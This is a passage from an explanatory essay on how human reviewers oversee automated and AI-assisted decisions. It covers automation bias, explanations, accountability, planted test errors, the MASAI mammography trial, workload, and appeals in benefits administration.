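Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, and rely on it more. Designers often add explanations in the hope that reviewers will notice faulty reasoning.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain from it. They ran five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to check. They helped little when the maze was easy, because solving it took about as much effort as checking the AI's answer. Explanations that were harder to follow worked less well. Larger rewards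 for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

Some administrative decisions are as easy to check as a route through a maze. South Africa's grant agency could show an official the deposit that led to a refusal next to the undertaker's invoice, and she could compare the two in a minute. But the German bank's phrase "unstable financial situation" gave its loan consultants nothing to check. Forecasts are even harder to check, because a clear account of how a program predicted reoffending still does not show whether the person will reoffend.

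### Accountability and training

Reviewers may check more carefully if they expect to answer for their mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using another simulated flight. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Those held accountable for other parts of the task, such as responding quickly, did not show the same improvement.

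What an organisation holds its staff accountable for therefore matters. The target that STAT reported at UnitedHealth and the penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model both give staff a reason to go along with the machine. To hold reviewers accountable for accuracy, an agency has to know which decisions were right, and finding out takes a lot of staff time. If a second employee decided 200 of a reviewer's files afresh, at five minutes each, the work would take about 17 hours. If the machine errs in 1 per cent of cases, those files would contain only about two of its errors, too few to judge the reviewer by.

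Training is cheaper, but the evidence for it is weaker. Buçinca and colleagues cite clinical studies in which intervening during the decision improved diagnosis more than training beforehand. In Skitka's earlier experiment, learning about automation errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

In *Short-Term AI Literacy Intervention Does Not Reduce Over-Reliance on Incorrect ChatGPT Recommendations* (2025), Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru gave some secondary-school pupils a short text on how ChatGPT works and how to use it. All the pupils then solved maths puzzles with recommendations, half of which were wrong, and adopted 52.1 per cent of the wrong ones. The text did not significantly reduce this share, but it made pupils ignore more of the correct recommendations. In a benefits office, the same response would raise the false-override rate without improving the catch rate.

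A short text for teenagers is a weak test of professional training. A general warning that machines make mistakes is also different from teaching people about the subject they are deciding on. Beck and colleagues' volunteers least often caught the errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules, so teaching them those rules might have helped more than telling them to be careful.

### Planted errors

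Airports test baggage screeners with software called *threat image projection*, which adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags and alerts screeners when they miss one. Screeners see apparent threats more often and get feedback, and managers can measure how many of the planted images screeners catch.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested part of this idea on volunteers in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). They gave the volunteers brief periods of practice in which targets were common and every answer received feedback. Afterwards, the volunteers kept a better threshold for reporting targets, even when targets were rare and feedback was poor. This supports the reasoning behind planted images but does not show how well they work at an airport.

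An agency with 100 wrong decisions among 10,000 could add 400 invented files with wrong decisions. Almost 5 per cent of the files that reviewers read would then contain errors, instead of 1 per cent. The extra files would take about 33 hours to read, and the agency would need to make sure that no invented refusal reached a real claimant. It should also track the false-override rate, since a reviewer who expects more errors will probably change more correct outputs.

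An organisation that tests reviewers with planted errors can only plant faults that somebody there recognises. Australia's Department of Human Services could have tested its staff with misspelt names or missing payslips, but it is unlikely to have planted a debt calculated by averaging income while it was defending that method. Reviewers could have scored perfectly on such a test and still passed on the mistakes that averaging caused. Outsiders, such as tribunal members or welfare lawyers, could choose some of the test files to reduce this problem.

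### The MASAI breast-screening trial

These remedies are all meant to make reviewers more careful with every case they receive. Swedish researchers instead used a machine to select which cases should get the most human attention, and tested this in a working breast-screening programme. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support.

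*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A commercial program called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7 per cent of the total. If the program failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

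Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas on the image, but radiologists had instructions to keep these marks hidden until they had finished reading the image themselves. The program also flagged roughly the riskiest 1 per cent of examinations. Radiologists were supposed to recall the women examined for further tests unless the finding was obviously false.

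Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists. Cancer is rarer among low-scoring examinations, so a radiologist should need stronger evidence to recall a woman with a low score than one with a high score. The low-prevalence effect shifts people's thresholds in the same direction, but in MASAI the shift followed each woman's estimated risk.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
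|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

AI support reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent and increased the number of cancers found by 29 per cent, with almost no change in false alarms. The last row shows *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They were the trial's main measure because they include cancers that radiologists missed.

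Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The interval-cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent, and they succeeded. They did not show that it lowered the rate, since the difference could easily be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count but is a stronger claim than the statistics support.

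Sensitivity, here the share of screening and interval cancers found at screening, was 80.5 per cent with AI support and 73.8 per cent without. Most of that increase came from finding more cancers at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4 per cent. Some of the additional cancers might never have harmed the women, and treating those would do more harm than good. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which is reassuring, but among invasive cancers the largest increase was in the lowest grade.

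The radiologists often overruled the program, recalling only 38.9 per cent of the 655 women it had flagged as at extra-high risk. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should have the final decision. The percentage alone does not show that the radiologists were right, but recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have meant about 3,800 recalls instead of 1,110. A program deciding alone would probably use a stricter cut-off, though. MASAI had no group in which the program decided alone, so the trial compares two ways of using radiologists and cannot show that they improved on the program.

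Other trials suggest that the result depends on how radiologists and AI share the work. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist with AI found about 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found about 2 per cent fewer. Neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. In Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each image, a study found that AI support raised detection by 13.8 per cent. The review averages the results of these two studies and MASAI but advises against using the average, because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

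Differences between the studies may explain why MASAI succeeded when radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment left most wrong suggestions uncorrected. Dratsch and colleagues made 30 per cent of the suggestions wrong and did not ask radiologists to read the image before seeing them. Fourteen of MASAI's 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening images. MASAI's radiologists also learned from later tests whether the women they recalled had cancer, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that this feedback may have helped them improve during the trial. The trial did not test the hidden marks, the scores and the division of work separately, so nobody can tell which mattered most.

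Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Administrative offices would face a further difficulty, because Transpara's score predicts cancer, which a laboratory can confirm, while a benefits agency dividing work the same way would need a score for the chance that a decision is wrong. A program that counts funeral money as income might treat the resulting refusal as certain to be correct.

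### Time, paperwork and the power to stop

A reviewer with a well-designed screen can still lack time or authority. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) argues that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on their own judgement in the time available, but he does not test this claim. Crick is a scientific adviser to the UK government, writing in a personal capacity.

In four workshops, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks. The workshops produced ideas for better screens but did not compare what share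 of errors people caught under different time limits.

Grimon and Mills found most of the benefit of Colorado's risk score in cases that were uncertain or discussed at length. But the teams chose which cases to discuss at length, so the extra time may not have caused the benefit. An agency could test whether extra time helps by randomly assigning reviewers either 50 or 100 files a day, with the same planted errors in both workloads.

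Staff could also face the same amount of paperwork whether they agree or disagree with the machine. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, extra typing discouraged both right and wrong rejections, which gives this measure some support. Requiring a written reason for every approval would take 167 hours for 10,000 approvals, at a minute each. Shortening the form for overrides would take less staff time.

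Reviewers who can halt a whole run of decisions can stop a repeated error instead of correcting it one file at a time. Suppose a reviewer realises after 20 files that a program is about to refuse 2,000 people for the same bad reason. Overriding decisions helps only the people whose files reach her, while halting the run would protect the other 1,980 as well. A mistaken halt could delay everyone's payments, so the agency might let her stop only the refusals made under the suspect rule, and require a senior official to confirm or lift the halt within a day. The case for this power rests on failures such as Robodebt rather than on a trial.

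### Colleagues, developers and appeals

In *Humans-around-the-loop* (June 2026), Banks argues that oversight depends on relations among the professionals who use a system, and on their relations with its developers and the people their decisions affect. She draws on sociological research into expertise to question the idea that oversight is a skill one person applies to one machine. She expects AI to weaken relations between colleagues, because someone with a confident score or a persuasive written answer has less reason to ask for another opinion. She also wants professionals to help choose and correct the data and monitor the models.

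Banks does not test her theory, and existing evidence supports it only in part. Skitka's pairs of students caught no more errors than students working alone, so adding a colleague is not enough. But complaints from supply managers pushed the plant-breeding company's seed sorters to understand their machine, while the German loan consultants faced no such pressure. A second person seems more useful if she knows something the reviewer does not, or is affected by the result.

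Appeals can expose errors, because the person affected often knows which fact the machine got wrong. A reviewer who learns the outcome can correct her habits, and developers who see many similar reversals can look for a fault in the rule. Laboratory studies, including Wolfe and colleagues' study of practice periods, support feedback in general, but those volunteers received feedback on every answer. Appeals mostly reveal wrong refusals, since people seldom appeal against a payment they should not have received. Staff who heard only about appeals might therefore become too ready to approve claims. An agency could correct for this by having a random sample of files, including approvals, decided again and telling staff the results.

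The feedback also has to lead someone to change the rule, and the tribunal's decisions on Robodebt did not. An agency could require the official in charge of a rule to suspend it after a set number of similar reversals, unless she explains in writing why they do not apply to other cases. This would itself be a mechanical rule, and a few unusual appeals could trigger it wrongly, but it would make it harder for senior officials to overlook a fault that their staff and the tribunal had already found.
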